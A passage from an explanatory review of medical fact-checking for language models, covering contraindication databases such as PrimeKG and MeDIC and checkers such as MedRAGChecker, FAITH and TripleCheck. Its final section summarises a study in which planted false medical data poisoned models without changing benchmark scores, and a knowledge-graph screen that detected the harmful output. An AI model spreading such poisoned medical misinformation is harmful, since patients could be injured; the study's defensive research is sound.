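|---|---|---|
| **Medically true** | Omeprazole treats reflux. (The patient takes it.) | Aluminum hydroxide treats reflux. (The record does not mention it.) |
| **Medically false** | Atenolol treats reflux. (The record mentions both, but atenolol is for high blood pressure.) | Insulin treats reflux. (The record does not mention insulin.) |

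A false statement counts as "supported" if the record simply mentions both the drug and the disease. This standard is much looser than textual support, since no careful reader would conclude from the record that atenolol treats reflux.

Qu and Färber single out two errors as dangerous. The *hallucinated support rate* is the share of true but unsupported statements that a model classes as true and supported. The *truth inversion rate* is the share of false but "supported" statements that it classes as true and supported:

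$$\text{HSR} = \frac{\text{true, unsupported} \rightarrow \text{true, supported}}{\text{all true, unsupported}} \qquad \text{TIR} = \frac{\text{false, supported} \rightarrow \text{true, supported}}{\text{all false, supported}}$$

They trained 13 open models on the task. Hallucinated support ranged from 20.5% to 40.9%, and truth inversion from 15.3% to 31.6%. The model with the best overall score, Llama-3.3-70B, did not have the lowest rate of either error. GPT-4o and GPT-5, which received no special training, scored only about 30 out of 100 on overall F1.

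To reduce these errors, Qu and Färber changed a standard training method called direct preference optimization. The method gives a model pairs of statements, one preferred and one rejected. A number *S* measures how far training has moved the model toward the preferred statement, and it is negative if the model has moved the wrong way. For each pair, the new method minimizes

$$-\log \sigma(S) + \lambda \cdot \mathbb{1}[S < 0] \cdot S^2$$

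where σ(*S*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˢ). The first term is the standard method. The second is an *asymmetric penalty*, which is zero when *S* is positive and grows with the square of *S* when it is negative. With λ = 0.5, the setting they used, an *S* of −1 adds 0.5 to a standard loss of 1.3, while an *S* of −3 adds 4.5 to a standard loss of 3.0. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the model gets most badly wrong.

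The best version paired preferred statements that were true and supported with rejected ones that were true but unsupported. For Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the overall F1 score from 61.5 to 77.9, cut hallucinated support from 28.2% to 18.2%, and reduced truth inversion from 21.1% to zero. The standard method alone made both errors more common. However, the penalty depends on how wrong the model is, not on how much harm the error could do, so a confident mistake about an antacid receives the same penalty as an equally confident one about a contraindication.

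The benchmark also has little to do with whether a drug is suitable. Only 1,250 of its 37,144 questions (3.4%) use a contraindication, while nearly half use the relation "treats." If the record of a patient with asthma showed that a doctor had prescribed propranolol for migraine, "Propranolol treats migraine" would be true and supported, and the training rewards that answer. The open models are also fairly old, mostly Llama, Mistral and Qwen releases from 2023 to 2025.

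### Combining the record with a list of contraindications

Du and colleagues tested suitability more directly by joining MIMIC-IV records to PrimeKG. They asked Qwen3.5-35B, a 2026 model, whether a drug was contraindicated for a particular intensive-care patient. Every prompt gave the patient's age, sex, medications and any coded diagnoses from earlier admissions. Some prompts also included the patient's test results and scan reports, some included PrimeKG's full list of contraindications for the drug, and others included both or neither.

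One patient was an 83-year-old woman taking vancomycin, an antibiotic. Her creatinine level was above 4, and PrimeKG lists kidney disease as a contraindication to the drug. The model assigned "yes" a probability of 3% with her test results alone, less than 1% with the PrimeKG list alone, 65% with both, and 1% with neither.

The same pattern appeared in the wider test. The table gives *balanced accuracy*, the average of a model's accuracy on questions where the answer is "yes" and its accuracy on questions where the answer is "no," so guessing scores 50%.

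| Information added | Condition shown by laboratory results | Condition named in a scan report |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50.7% | 49.6% |
| The patient's results and reports | 51.6% | 51.9% |
| PrimeKG's list | 56.0% | 54.6% |
| Both | 63.6% | 75.1% |

Neither source helped much without the other. Even with both, the model did only modestly better than guessing when it had to recognize a condition from laboratory values. It did better when a report named the condition, probably because it could match the words to the list.

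The test's "yes" and "no" questions compare different drugs for the same patient, so they do not show whether the model's answer would change from "yes" to "no" if the patient's kidneys recovered. The answer key, PrimeKG, contains errors and counts many warnings as contraindications. Doctors often give vancomycin to patients with poor kidney function and adjust the dose, so "yes" is a questionable answer for the 83-year-old woman.

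A smaller test kept the drug the same and changed the patient. It used 70 questions about participants in a long-running study of Alzheimer's disease, whose medical histories were available. Qwen3.5-9B scored 78.6% when given both the patient's details and PrimeKG's list, and no more than 57.1% when given only one of them.

This kind of question may not require a language model. On a similar set of 114 questions, Du and colleagues also tried a program that checked whether any of the patient's conditions were on PrimeKG's list. Given one patient for whom the drug was contraindicated and one for whom it was not, the program would rank them correctly about 96% of the time, compared with 86% for the language model. The program had an advantage because the answer key came from the same database. Still, once a record names the patient's conditions, applying a simple contraindication mostly means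 looking it up, and the result depends heavily on what the database contains.

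## How databases record contraindications

A knowledge graph either links propranolol to asthma or does not. A link labeled "contraindication" means that somebody judged asthma a reason to avoid the drug. The label does not record who made the judgment, when, or whether they meant to rule the drug out or to advise caution. Finding this out requires tracing the entry back through the databases that copied it.

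### Where PrimeKG's entries come from

Several of the experiments described so far use PrimeKG, a knowledge graph. In *Building a knowledge graph to enable precision medicine*, Chandak, Huang and Zitnik (2023) combined 20 sources to link 17,080 diseases with drugs, genes, symptoms and other entities. The graph has 9,388 indication edges, 30,675 contraindication edges and 2,568 edges for off-label uses. The published table gives double these figures because it counts each link in both directions. All three sets come from a copy of DrugCentral that the team downloaded on June 1, 2021.

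Up to 2012, DrugCentral in turn took most of its entries from OMOP, a shared data format for research on health records, according to *Exploring DrugCentral* (Halip, Avram and colleagues, 2023). OMOP's successor then restricted access to this material, and DrugCentral's curators began adding entries by hand from approved labels. They seem to have added few contraindications. *Prevalence and relationship with health of off-label and contraindicated drug use* (Blankart and Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that DrugCentral originally took 27,851 from OMOP, and its 2022 release contained 27,671 in total. Most of PrimeKG's contraindications are therefore probably at least 14 years old.

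The contraindication data probably originally came from First Databank, a company that sells drug data for clinical software. HL7 (2025), a standards organization, lists the company's "Indications and Contraindications" among the parts of the OMOP vocabulary that require a commercial license. This requirement would explain the restriction, although Halip and colleagues do not name the company.

### Prohibitions and warnings under one name

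A commercial origin would also help explain why, as Rayeed and colleagues found, so many of PrimeKG's "contraindications" correspond to warnings. Clinical software often lists several grades of risk as contraindications. NextGen's *Levels of Disease Contraindications*, a help page for a medical records system, describes three levels. Only the top one is called "contraindicated," and the lowest covers moderate risks for which there is little clinical data. If someone copies such a list without its grades, users can't tell a mild caution from a prohibition.

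Blankart and Lichtenberg compared DrugCentral with a national survey of 46,770 Americans and their 1.6 million prescriptions from 2016 to 2021. They took the database's entries literally, counting a prescription as contraindicated if the patient had any condition listed as a contraindication for the drug. By this measure, 54% of prescriptions were contraindicated, and only 33% were both for an approved use and free of contraindications.

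The researchers conclude that patients often take drugs that may harm them. Contraindicated use was associated with slightly worse health, even after they adjusted for age, diagnoses and other factors, but this may be because sicker patients need riskier drugs. More than half of American prescriptions appeared contraindicated, more likely because the database entries are broad than because so many prescriptions break a firm rule. The matching added to the problem because the researchers used only the first three characters of each diagnosis code, which are the same for every stage of chronic kidney disease. A drug ruled out only in the last stages would therefore appear contraindicated in all of them.

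Du and colleagues found similar evidence in hospital records. They measured how strongly having a disease was associated with receiving a drug, where zero means no association and a negative number means that doctors avoid the combination. PrimeKG's indications averaged +1.13. Its contraindications averaged +0.12, about the same as drug–disease pairs with no entry (+0.08), so doctors did not avoid them as a group.

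Some individual entries matched prescribing more closely. Du and colleagues split the patients into two halves and looked for patterns that appeared in both. They found 649 contraindications that doctors consistently followed and 1,817 that they consistently went against. Prescribing is an imperfect test of whether an entry is right, since intensive-care doctors sometimes have to accept a serious risk, and patients with heart disease receive many heart drugs, including ones with warnings about the heart. More worryingly, the study's language model relied on both groups of entries to about the same extent. It apparently had no way to distinguish sound contraindications from ones that doctors routinely disregard.

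### MeDIC and its links to the labels

A newer database, *Medicines, Diseases, Indications, and Contraindications (MeDIC)* (DeLuca, Matentzoglu and colleagues, 2025), uses only documents from drug regulators and links every entry to its source document, which makes the entries much easier to check. Its indications come from the United States, Europe and Japan, but its contraindications come only from US labels.

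The team downloaded more than 50,000 label files and used the language model Gemini 2.0 to list the diseases in each passage about contraindications. Other software matched each disease name to an entry in Mondo, a standard catalog of diseases, and GPT-4o checked the match. This produced 3,982 contraindications for 994 drugs, about four per drug. Then and colleagues counted a similar number by hand, 4.6 firm entries per US label, although their count also included allergies and drug combinations.

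PrimeKG has about three contraindications for every indication, while MeDIC has nearly three indications for every contraindication. Both databases can match their sources, because MeDIC takes its contraindications from passages that state them, while PrimeKG includes many risks that a drug label would list under warnings. A checker that used only MeDIC would raise fewer false alarms but miss serious dangers that appear elsewhere on the label.

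DeLuca and colleagues tested the extraction on 100 randomly chosen passages and found 96 fully satisfactory. In the other four, the model had included a disease that the text mentioned but did not list as an indication, or had added indications not explicitly in the text. All 100 passages concerned indications, and the team reports no similar test for contraindications, so the 96% figure is encouraging about the method but does not measure how accurate the contraindications are.

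### Graphs built to find new uses for drugs

Many medical knowledge graphs contain no contraindications, because their builders wanted to find new uses for existing drugs. *Systematic integration of biomedical knowledge prioritizes drugs for repurposing* (2017) introduced Hetionet, which has more than two million edges of 24 types. Only two types link a drug directly to a disease, and both describe a benefit: "treats" (755 edges), for drugs that change the course of a disease, and "palliates" (390), for drugs that only relieve its symptoms.

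The Hetionet project used its graph to train a program that predicts treatments, and labeled every drug–disease pair that was not a known treatment a "non-treatment." This label covers drugs that would harm the patient, drugs that would do nothing, and drugs that nobody has tried for the disease. Telling these groups apart mattered little for predicting treatments, but it is essential for a safety check.

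Hetionet also has 138,944 edges for side effects, but these cannot substitute for the missing contraindications. A condition that a drug can cause is not necessarily one that rules out using the drug.

The Drug Repurposing Knowledge Graph (DRKG), which Ioannidis, Song and colleagues (2020) released to help find treatments for Covid-19, is larger but has the same gap. It has 83,895 links between compounds and diseases. Of these, 77,782 (93%) come from GNBR, a collection of relations that software extracted from research abstracts. Another 4,968 come from the drug database DrugBank, and the remaining 1,145 are Hetionet's two sets.

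DRKG's relation glossary has no type for contraindications. The types taken from GNBR include treatment, prevention, relief of symptoms and a role in causing disease. The closest type to a safety warning is "side effect/adverse event," which has the same limitation as Hetionet's side effects. This matters because developers have used DRKG to score medical claims.

| Database | Contraindications | Links that describe a benefit | Main source of the drug–disease links |
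|---|---|---|---|
| DrugCentral (2022 release) | 27,671 | 11,775 indications, 2,542 off-label uses | OMOP up to 2012, then labels |
| PrimeKG | 30,675 | 9,388 indications, 2,568 off-label uses | DrugCentral |
| MeDIC | 3,982 | 11,068 indications | Regulators' documents |
| Hetionet | None | 755 "treats," 390 "palliates" | Collections of known treatments |
| DRKG | None | Most of 83,895 links of several kinds | Research abstracts |

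### A missing edge does not mean the drug is safe

Even a graph that records contraindications will lack some of them. For example, the US label for tirzepatide, a drug for diabetes and obesity, rules it out for anyone who has had medullary thyroid carcinoma, a rare cancer. The FDA first approved the drug in 2022, a year after Chandak and colleagues copied DrugCentral, so PrimeKG cannot contain a contraindication from that label. The gap is easy to overlook because PrimeKG does include tirzepatide, and a search returns other facts about the drug but no warning.

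Edges can also be lost when researchers translate one database's terms into another's. DrugCentral uses 1,467 terms for the conditions in its contraindications, of which 1,206 (82%) have a match in SNOMED, a widely used medical vocabulary, but only 443 (30%) have one in the Disease Ontology. Researchers who cannot match a term may drop it. *Time-resolved evaluation of compound repositioning predictions on a text-mined knowledge network* describes discarding conditions such as "Prevention of Stress Ulcer" from DrugCentral's indications for this reason, and the same can happen to contraindications.

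Catalogs change too. Rayeed and colleagues found that 14% of PrimeKG's disease identifiers were not in the October 2026 release of Mondo. Some may be codes that PrimeKG created when it merged diseases. A program that searches by current identifiers could miss an edge that is in the graph.

Under First Databank's license terms, users should not take the lack of a warning to mean that a drug is safe or suitable for any given patient (First DataBank, 2018). If DrugCentral's older entries did come from this company, they were passed on without this caution.

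### Disease families and their subtypes

Databases arrange diseases in a hierarchy, with broad families at the top and specific subtypes below. A contraindication normally passes down this hierarchy but not up. For a drug *D*, a disease family *f* and one of its subtypes *s*,

$$\text{contraindicated}(D, f) \Rightarrow \text{contraindicated}(D, s) \qquad\qquad \text{contraindicated}(D, s) \not\Rightarrow \text{contraindicated}(D, f)$$

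Propranolol is contraindicated in asthma, so it is also contraindicated in allergic asthma. Combined contraceptive pills are contraindicated for a 25-year-old woman who has migraine with aura, but not necessarily for every 25-year-old woman with migraine. If a patient's record lists only "migraine," it is unknown whether the pills are contraindicated until someone asks about aura.

To apply the rule, software can look for entries under the patient's disease and then under each broader category, such as "allergic asthma" and then "asthma", or it can copy each entry to every subtype in advance. MeDIC offers a separate list made by copying, in which 3,982 contraindications become about 248,000. DeLuca and colleagues stress that nobody should read the added entries as official contraindications, and they mark the files accordingly. Copying also spreads mistakes to every subtype, such as an entry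 that is too broad because it has lost a limiting condition.

A search that climbs from a disease to broader terms will miss a contraindication recorded only under a narrower term. For example, PrimeKG records a contraindication between ciprofloxacin and "adult-onset myasthenia gravis". If the graph held only this entry, a search that climbed from "myasthenia gravis" would never reach it.

Chandak and colleagues also removed part of the hierarchy by merging diseases with nearly identical names, including names that differed only in a final number. This reduced 22,205 entries to 17,080. Merging makes sense for entries such as "Autism, susceptibility to, 1" and "Autism, susceptibility to, 2", which have no obvious clinical meaning. But when numbered types of a disease do differ, merging extends a rule about one type to all of them, which is the inference the hierarchy does not allow.

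Searches across a family of related conditions also need careful reading. *SIDEKICK* (2026), another drug database, gives an example query that finds 184 drugs contraindicated in conditions grouped under "abnormality of the kidney." Each drug is contraindicated in at least one of these conditions, but not necessarily in all of them, so it would be a mistake to tell a patient with kidney stones to avoid all 184.

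### When a drug both treats a disease and is ruled out in it

A drug can be both indicated and contraindicated for the same disease. For example, under its US label, the beta-blocker carvedilol is indicated for chronic heart failure but contraindicated in patients whose heart failure has worsened so much that they need intravenous drugs to strengthen the heartbeat. If a database reduces both conditions to "heart failure," it will record carvedilol as both a treatment for heart failure and contraindicated in it.

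DeLuca and colleagues acknowledge that MeDIC's extraction can lose part of a contraindication. If a label rules out a drug for patients who have both the disease it treats and some other feature, the extraction may record the disease without the feature.

PrimeKG has similar entries. *Combining LLMs and Knowledge Graphs to Reduce Hallucinations in Question Answering* (2024) includes test questions with answers drawn from part of PrimeKG. For the question of which drugs are contraindicated in dermatitis, the answer is hydrocortisone, cortisone acetate and triamcinolone. These are steroids, and hydrocortisone cream is a standard treatment for many kinds of dermatitis. The entries may come from a warning about one kind, such as the rash around the mouth that steroid creams can make worse.

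No fixed order of priority resolves such pairs. Putting the contraindication first would deny carvedilol to stable patients, while putting the indication first would approve it in an acute crisis. It is safer to treat the conflict as a sign that the database is missing a detail, then look for that detail on the label and in the patient's record.

### What an edge leaves out

An edge in PrimeKG consists of a relation and the index numbers of the two things it connects. It has no field for anything else a drug label might specify.

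| Detail | What the label or its history shows | What an edge would record |
|---|---|---|
| Dose | Some British contraindications for rosuvastatin apply only at 40 mg | The drug is contraindicated in the condition |
| Severity | Metformin is ruled out below an eGFR of 30 | Metformin is contraindicated in kidney disease |
| Exceptions | Valproate is ruled out in pregnancy for migraine, but not always for epilepsy | Valproate is contraindicated in pregnancy |
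| Date | The FDA changed metformin's kidney limit in 2016 | The same edge before and after the change |

Losing the date is more serious when the other details are lost too. The metformin edge never contained a number, so nothing in it looked wrong when the FDA replaced the old limit, and a reviewer would have no reason to correct it.

Some formats record more detail. FHIR, HL7's standard for exchanging health data, gives a contraindication separate fields for the disease's status, the patient's other conditions, the purpose of the treatment and other therapies. MeDIC attaches extra links to some of its edges. For example, its entry for rituximab in Wegener's granulomatosis, an inflammation of the blood vessels, includes links showing that the drug is for adults and is taken with steroids.

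These fields are hard to fill in. Schechner and colleagues could express fewer than half of the contraindications on German labels in standard codes. DeLuca and colleagues found that language models sometimes omit a crucial qualifier. For example, vemurafenib is meant for melanomas with a particular mutation, but a model may record only "melanoma."

A checker can avoid some of this difficulty by using an edge only as a signal that a risk exists, then reading the label for the details. MeDIC supports this because each entry can be traced to its source document. An edge in PrimeKG has no such reference, so the checker has to find the right label and the right sentence in it.

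## Checking a claim against both text and a database

A checker that consults both retrieved passages and a knowledge graph needs a rule for when they disagree. MedRAGChecker, built by Ji and colleagues, computes a score from each source and combines the two. The first of the paper's two versions, from January 2026, used DRKG, the graph of drugs, genes and diseases that has no links for contraindications. The later revision added BioPortal, an online collection of medical vocabularies, and a stricter rule for when the database may change a verdict. It repeats the January version's main results and adds new ones.

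### From a claim to a combined score

The system first rewrites each statement in an answer as a triple, such as "Ibuprofen, may cause, GI bleeding." Three small language models then compare the triple with the retrieved passages and assign probabilities to Entail, Neutral and Contradict. Some of the models are better at recognizing support and others at recognizing contradictions, so the system weights them separately for each verdict *y*:

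$$w_m^{(y)} = \frac{F1_m^{(y)}}{\sum_{m'} F1_{m'}^{(y)}}$$

Here F1 measures how well model *m* reproduces GPT-4.1's use of that verdict. The weighted probability of Entail is the text score, *p*. The weighting did not help with contradictions, where the combined F1 is 41.3 in both versions, slightly below the 42.4 that the revision gives for the best of the three models alone. The main advantage of small models is their lower cost, about $0.0004 per claim compared with $0.02 for GPT-4.1.

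Next, the system looks for the triple in the graph. With DRKG, it compares the names in the claim with those in the graph and maps the claim's verb to one of DRKG's relation types. A claim that a drug is safe for someone has to go under a type such as treatment, because DRKG has no closer type. Reviewers checked 100 of these matches for the revision and found the subject correct in 78%, the object in 76% and the relation in 89.2%. Ji and colleagues also report 82% for the whole triple, but they count a triple as correct only if all three parts are correct, so the figure cannot exceed 76%.

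The system then estimates how plausible the link is, using a method called TransE. TransE gives each drug or disease a position in an abstract space and each relation a displacement. Training adjusts these so that, for links in the graph, starting at the drug and moving by "treats" leads close to the disease. For a drug at **h**, a relation **r** and a disease at **t**, the plausibility depends on the distance *d* by which this movement misses:

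$$d = \lVert \mathbf{h} + \mathbf{r} - \mathbf{t} \rVert \qquad\qquad \sigma(-d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{d}}$$

A distance cannot be negative, so the plausibility never exceeds 0.5, even for a perfect fit. It is 0.27 at a distance of 1 and 0.007 at a distance of 5. The system mixes it with *m*, the similarity between the names in the claim and those in the graph, to produce the graph score:

$$g = (1-\alpha)\,\sigma(-d) + \alpha\, m$$

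A close match between names raises the score, although it shows only that the system found the right entries, not that the claim is true.

The last step combines the two scores:

$$P^{*} = \sigma\big(\beta\,\text{logit}(p) + (1-\beta)\,\text{logit}(g)\big) \qquad\qquad \text{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

The number β is the weight on the text. If the system cannot match a claim to the graph, the claim keeps its text score, so *P*\* = *p*. A contraindication missing from the graph therefore has no effect on the verdict.

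### The aspirin example in numbers

The claim recommending aspirin for children with viral infections had a text score of 0.93, which has a logit of 2.59. With equal weighting and a graph score of 0.5, the combined score is σ(1.29), or 0.78, so the claim still counts as supported. The published illustration has a combined score of 0.20, which would require a graph score near 0.005. Its graph score is instead −0.70, which the formulas cannot produce because *g* lies between 0 and 1 and a negative number has no logit.

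The revision includes another illustration, for the claim that aspirin is safe for these children. Its text score is 0.93, its graph score 0.05 and its combined score 0.18. These numbers are at least possible, but they require a text weight of about 0.26, and Ji and colleagues recommend 0.7. The formula gives these combined scores for a text score of 0.93:

| Graph score | Equal weighting (β = 0.5) | Recommended weighting (β = 0.7) |
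|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| 0.005 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.44 |

The recommended cutoff for support is 0.5. At the recommended weighting, the system would therefore approve both aspirin claims unless the graph score fell below about 0.002.

Graph scores can get that low because the revision recommends rescaling them so that the lowest in a development set becomes almost 0 and the highest almost 1. A claim can therefore score near 0 just for ranking near the bottom, even if the graph contains no evidence of harm.

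A low combined score is also not a warning. The graph changes only the score for Entail, which the system compares with the text models' unchanged scores for Neutral and Contradict before picking the highest. A dangerous claim can therefore be labeled Neutral, as can a harmless claim that the passages do not cover.

### Why a lower SafetyErr is hard to interpret

Ji and colleagues measure dangerous mistakes with a rate they call SafetyErr:

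$$\text{SafetyErr} = \frac{\text{safety-critical claims labeled Contradict}}{\text{all safety-critical claims}}$$

Safety-critical claims are those that the system matches to a drug–disease or drug–side-effect relation. In the January version, SafetyErr fell for all four of the models that wrote the answers once the team added the graph. An appendix to the revision gives these figures:

| Model that wrote the answers | Text only | Text and DRKG |
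|---|---|---|
| Med-Qwen2-7B | 19.6% | 12.6% |
| Med42-Llama3-8B | 28.9% | 19.6% |
| Meditron3-8B | 29.0% | 22.0% |
| PMC-LLaMA-13B | 63.2% | 54.3% |

(The revision's main table has 27.2% instead of 22.0% for Meditron3-8B, which is still a decrease.)

The paper treats a lower SafetyErr as better. That makes sense when one checker is used to compare several chatbots, because a lower rate means the chatbot made fewer mistakes that the checker can detect. But in this comparison the answers stayed the same and only the checker changed, so a lower rate means that the checker flagged fewer errors, not that it caught more contraindication violations.

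Suppose a set of answers contains 100 safety-critical claims. The text check labels 20 of them Contradict and wrongly approves five others that violate contraindications. If the graph moves those five to Contradict, SafetyErr rises from 20% to 25%. If it instead clears seven of the original 20, SafetyErr falls to 13%, whether those seven were false alarms or real dangers.

The graph may still have improved the verdicts. The text models are poor at recognizing contradictions, so some of their Contradict verdicts are probably wrong, and overturning those would be useful. SafetyErr cannot show whether this happened. Ji and colleagues advise caution in interpreting SafetyErr when the graph covers less than 70% of the claims, and DRKG contains only 62.7% of the pairs of terms in their claims.

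### What the human reviewers could see

The most direct evidence that the graph helps comes from a comparison with human verdicts. Two graduate students with biomedical or health training judged claims whose verdict changed when the system consulted the graph. The text-only checker agreed with them 63.4% of the time and the combined checker 69.8%. The revision attributes the gain to BioPortal, but the January version, which used DRKG, reported the same percentages, so it is unclear which graph produced them.

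The percentages also do not fit the description of the study. When two checkers give different verdicts on a claim, a reviewer can agree with at most one of them, so the two rates should add up to no more than 100%. They add up to 133.2%. Perhaps the sample included claims on which the checkers agreed. According to the revision, the sample had 86 claims, so the gain of 6.4 percentage points amounts to five or six claims, and Ji and colleagues call it only descriptive evidence.

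A bigger problem for contraindications is that the reviewers had to judge each claim by the retrieved passages alone. Suppose a claim recommends aspirin for children with fever, and the passages support it without mentioning Reye's syndrome. A reviewer who follows the instructions must answer Entail. If the graph then leads the checker to reject the claim, the rejection counts as a mistake. The study therefore could not identify contraindicated claims that the passages support.

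Another appendix sorts 199 changed verdicts by subject. The graph corrected 72% of the 47 about side effects and 68% of the 63 about treatments, but it made 23% of the 58 about lifestyle or general guidelines worse. Ji and colleagues write that the corrections to treatment claims mostly concerned contraindications, but give no separate count. A graph therefore seems more useful for drugs than for general health advice, though these results are weaker evidence about safety because the reviewers were not free to consult a drug label.

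### A larger database and a stricter rule

The revision is meant to keep the graph from overruling good evidence. Under *selective gating*, the graph can change a verdict only if the text score is above 0.7 and the graph score is below 0.3. The aspirin example fits this pattern, as did 12.3% of the claims that the system could match to the graph. BioPortal also covers 94.2% of the term pairs in the claims, far more than DRKG.

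Ji and colleagues conclude that coverage largely determines whether a graph helps. In their summary, DRKG raised the share of all claims labeled Contradict from 29.2% to 34.2%, while BioPortal lowered it to 25.2%. The first two figures match an average over four models, including PMC-LLaMA-13B, which the main comparison leaves out because the system extracted so few claims from its answers. Averaging the other three models gives a different picture:

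| Evidence used | Average share of claims labeled Contradict |
|---|---|
| Text only | 19.9% |
| Text and DRKG | 21.1% |
| Text and BioPortal, without gating | 20.4% |
| Text and BioPortal, with gating | 15.0% |

Without gating, BioPortal and DRKG differ by less than one point, although their coverage differs greatly. They also use different methods to match names and score links, so even a larger gap could not have been attributed to coverage alone.

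The results with gating are also puzzling. The rule lowers the Entail score when it applies and otherwise leaves it unchanged, so it should not be able to turn a Contradict verdict into Entail. Yet the share of claims labeled Entail rose for all three models, for example from 62.3% to 69.6% for Med-Qwen2-7B. The cause may be how the software converts the combined score back into a verdict, which the paper describes only briefly.

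BioPortal's scoring method raises a more serious concern about contraindications. It takes the highest of three signals:

- 0.9 if one term appears among the other's listed properties, such as its indications or contraindications;
- 0.8 if a mapping between vocabularies connects the two terms;
- 0.2 to 0.7 if the terms share broader categories.

As published, the method gives indications and contraindications the same score of 0.9. If BioPortal lists asthma as a contraindication to propranolol, the claim "Propranolol is safe for people with asthma" would score 0.9, far too high for the gating rule to apply. The software may include a check that the paper omits. Without one, a listed contraindication would make a dangerous claim look plausible.

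### FAITH: scoring paths through a graph

A checker can also work without retrieved passages. In *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) introduced FAITH, which judges each claim by how a medical knowledge graph connects the things the claim mentions. The study appeared in the proceedings of AAAI, a major AI conference, in March 2026.

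FAITH uses GPT-4o to extract claims as triples. It then matches their terms to the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), which combines more than 200 medical vocabularies and has over 23 million links among 3.4 million concepts. For each claim, the software finds the shortest path between the two terms. A path may be a single link or pass through other concepts, as when a drug acts on a protein that plays a part in a disease. For a path π through concepts *e*₁ to *e*ₖ, joined by relations *r*₁ to *r*ₖ₋₁, and a claim *c* with relation *r*, the score is

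$$W(\pi, c) = S(\pi, c)\left[\sum_{i=2}^{k-1}\frac{e^{100\,PR(e_i)}}{u(r_{i-1}, r)} + \frac{1}{u(r_{k-1}, r)}\right]^{-1}$$

*S* is the average similarity in meaning between the relations on the path and the relation in the claim. *PR* is PageRank, a measure of how central a concept is in the graph. It is high for generic concepts, which provide little evidence because they connect to almost everything. The function *u* is larger for relations that tend to occur together. Long paths and generic concepts make the bracket larger, which brings the score closer to zero. A single direct link scores *S* × *u*. An answer's score is the average of its claims' scores, from −1 (contradicts the graph) to 1 (agrees with it).

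FAITH can detect a contraindication only through *S*, the only part of the formula that can make a score negative. Zhou and colleagues include it for this reason and use "indication" and "contraindication" as their example of links with very different meanings. However, software that measures similarity between words often rates opposites as fairly similar, since they appear in similar sentences. If the software gave "treats" and "is contraindicated in" a similarity of 0.6, a link recording a contraindication would count as support for the claim that the drug treats the disease.

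FAITH's scores matched clinicians' ratings more closely than those of the other automatic measures in the study. Twenty UK clinicians, each with at least five years of practice, rated answers to 16 exam questions, some official and others from GPT-4o or Llama 3.1. FAITH's scores had a correlation of 0.696 with these ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. BLEU-4, an older measure that counts words shared with a reference answer, had a correlation of 0.081.

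The clinicians rated the official answers highest, then GPT-4o's, then Llama's. A measure that mostly just ranked these three sources correctly could correlate fairly well with their ratings, so a better guide to safety is whether FAITH finds the specific claim that is wrong. In each answer they considered less than fully factual, the clinicians marked the worst claim. FAITH identified these claims with a precision of 0.65 and a recall of 0.59, and in 83.6% of these answers the marked claim was among the five that FAITH scored lowest. That would help a person decide what to review, but it is not accurate enough to approve drug advice automatically.

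FAITH also helped decide when a model should not answer. When the researchers withheld the GPT-4o answers with the lowest FAITH scores, accuracy on the remaining exam questions improved more than when they withheld the answers GPT-4o was least certain about.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the quality of the graph and of the extracted claims. Results worsened when they deleted a random 20% of the graph's concepts or added false links equal to 20% of the existing ones. FAITH leaves a claim out of the score if it cannot match the claim's terms to the graph. This avoids guessing, but an answer with nine well-supported claims and one dangerous claim about a drug it cannot match could receive an excellent score.

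### TripleCheck: keeping the two verdicts apart

Blending the scores hides why a claim passed or failed. González, Boldsen and Hangelbroek (2025), in *TripleCheck*, take a different approach and show the user a separate result for each source. All three work at the drug company Novo Nordisk. Their system puts each claim into one of four categories:

| | Found in the graph | Not found in the graph |
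|---|---|---|
| **Found in the passages** | Fully supported | Supported by the passages only |
| **Not found in the passages** | Supported by the graph only | Unsupported |

The software adds a flag if either source contradicts the claim. When the graph has no matching link, it looks for documents that mention both terms and uses a language model to check whether they support the claim. This second search could be valuable for contraindications. For example, a search for documents that mention both aspirin and viral infections in children has a good chance of finding one about Reye's syndrome, even if the chatbot's original search missed it.

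González and colleagues tested TripleCheck on SciFact, a collection of scientific claims that experts have compared with research abstracts. It had an F1 of 0.70 without training on the collection. Two of the four similarly untrained models in their comparison scored higher, at 0.74 and 0.79. The test provides little evidence about the graph's value, because support from the graph alone was not enough for a claim to count as supported. The passages had to support all its parts.

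The categories were more informative than the overall score. About 10% of the claims labeled unsupported or contradicted in SciFact had support in the graph. One was that vitamin B12 deficiency raises blood levels of the amino acid homocysteine. This is well established, but the abstract supplied with the claim did not support it. A system with a single score might have treated the claim as false, whereas TripleCheck indicated that the answer needed a better source.

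One biomedical researcher reviewed 30 examples and found the separate results helpful. When only the graph supported a claim, the researcher suspected a gap in the search rather than a problem with the claim, and trusted the graph more. That may be reasonable for established biology, but it is risky for drug advice. TripleCheck could rate "Propranolol prevents migraine" as "fully supported", which could reassure a user even if the patient has asthma.

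González and colleagues call their evaluation preliminary and plan a proper user study. They also warn that marking every claim could overwhelm readers and that the extra checks slow the system down. Other researchers cannot fully reproduce the results because the graph and part of the extraction software are proprietary.

### Screening the output of a poisoned model

Researchers have also used graphs to detect deliberate misinformation. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary on a US government website about patient safety, describes a *Nature Medicine* study of the same title by Alber, Yang and colleagues. They simulated an attack by planting false medical information in a popular training dataset, then examined the models trained on it.

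*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports an attack in which misinformation made up only 0.001% of the training data but increased harmful responses by 4.8%. The poisoned models' scores on standard language tests did not change, so those tests would not have revealed the attack. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* concludes that benchmark scores cannot be the main evidence of safety, and recommends comparing models' output with medical databases.

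Alber and colleagues used a biomedical knowledge graph to screen for harmful output. Their screen caught 91.9% of the harmful output, and 81.3% of what it flagged was harmful. The reported F1 is 85.7%, although these two figures would give 86.3%. The study is stronger evidence for graph screening than MedRAGChecker's results because it measured how much harmful output the screen caught.

The false alarms would matter more in ordinary use, because the 81.3% depends on how common harmful output was in the test. If half of the test material was harmful, the screen must have wrongly flagged about 21% of the harmless half. With the same error rates, if only one response in every hundred were harmful, 4% of the flagged responses would be harmful.

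The attack also involved false information, which conflicts with what a good graph contains. A screen for falsehoods would still miss advice that is true but unsafe for the patient.

### What a sound test would need

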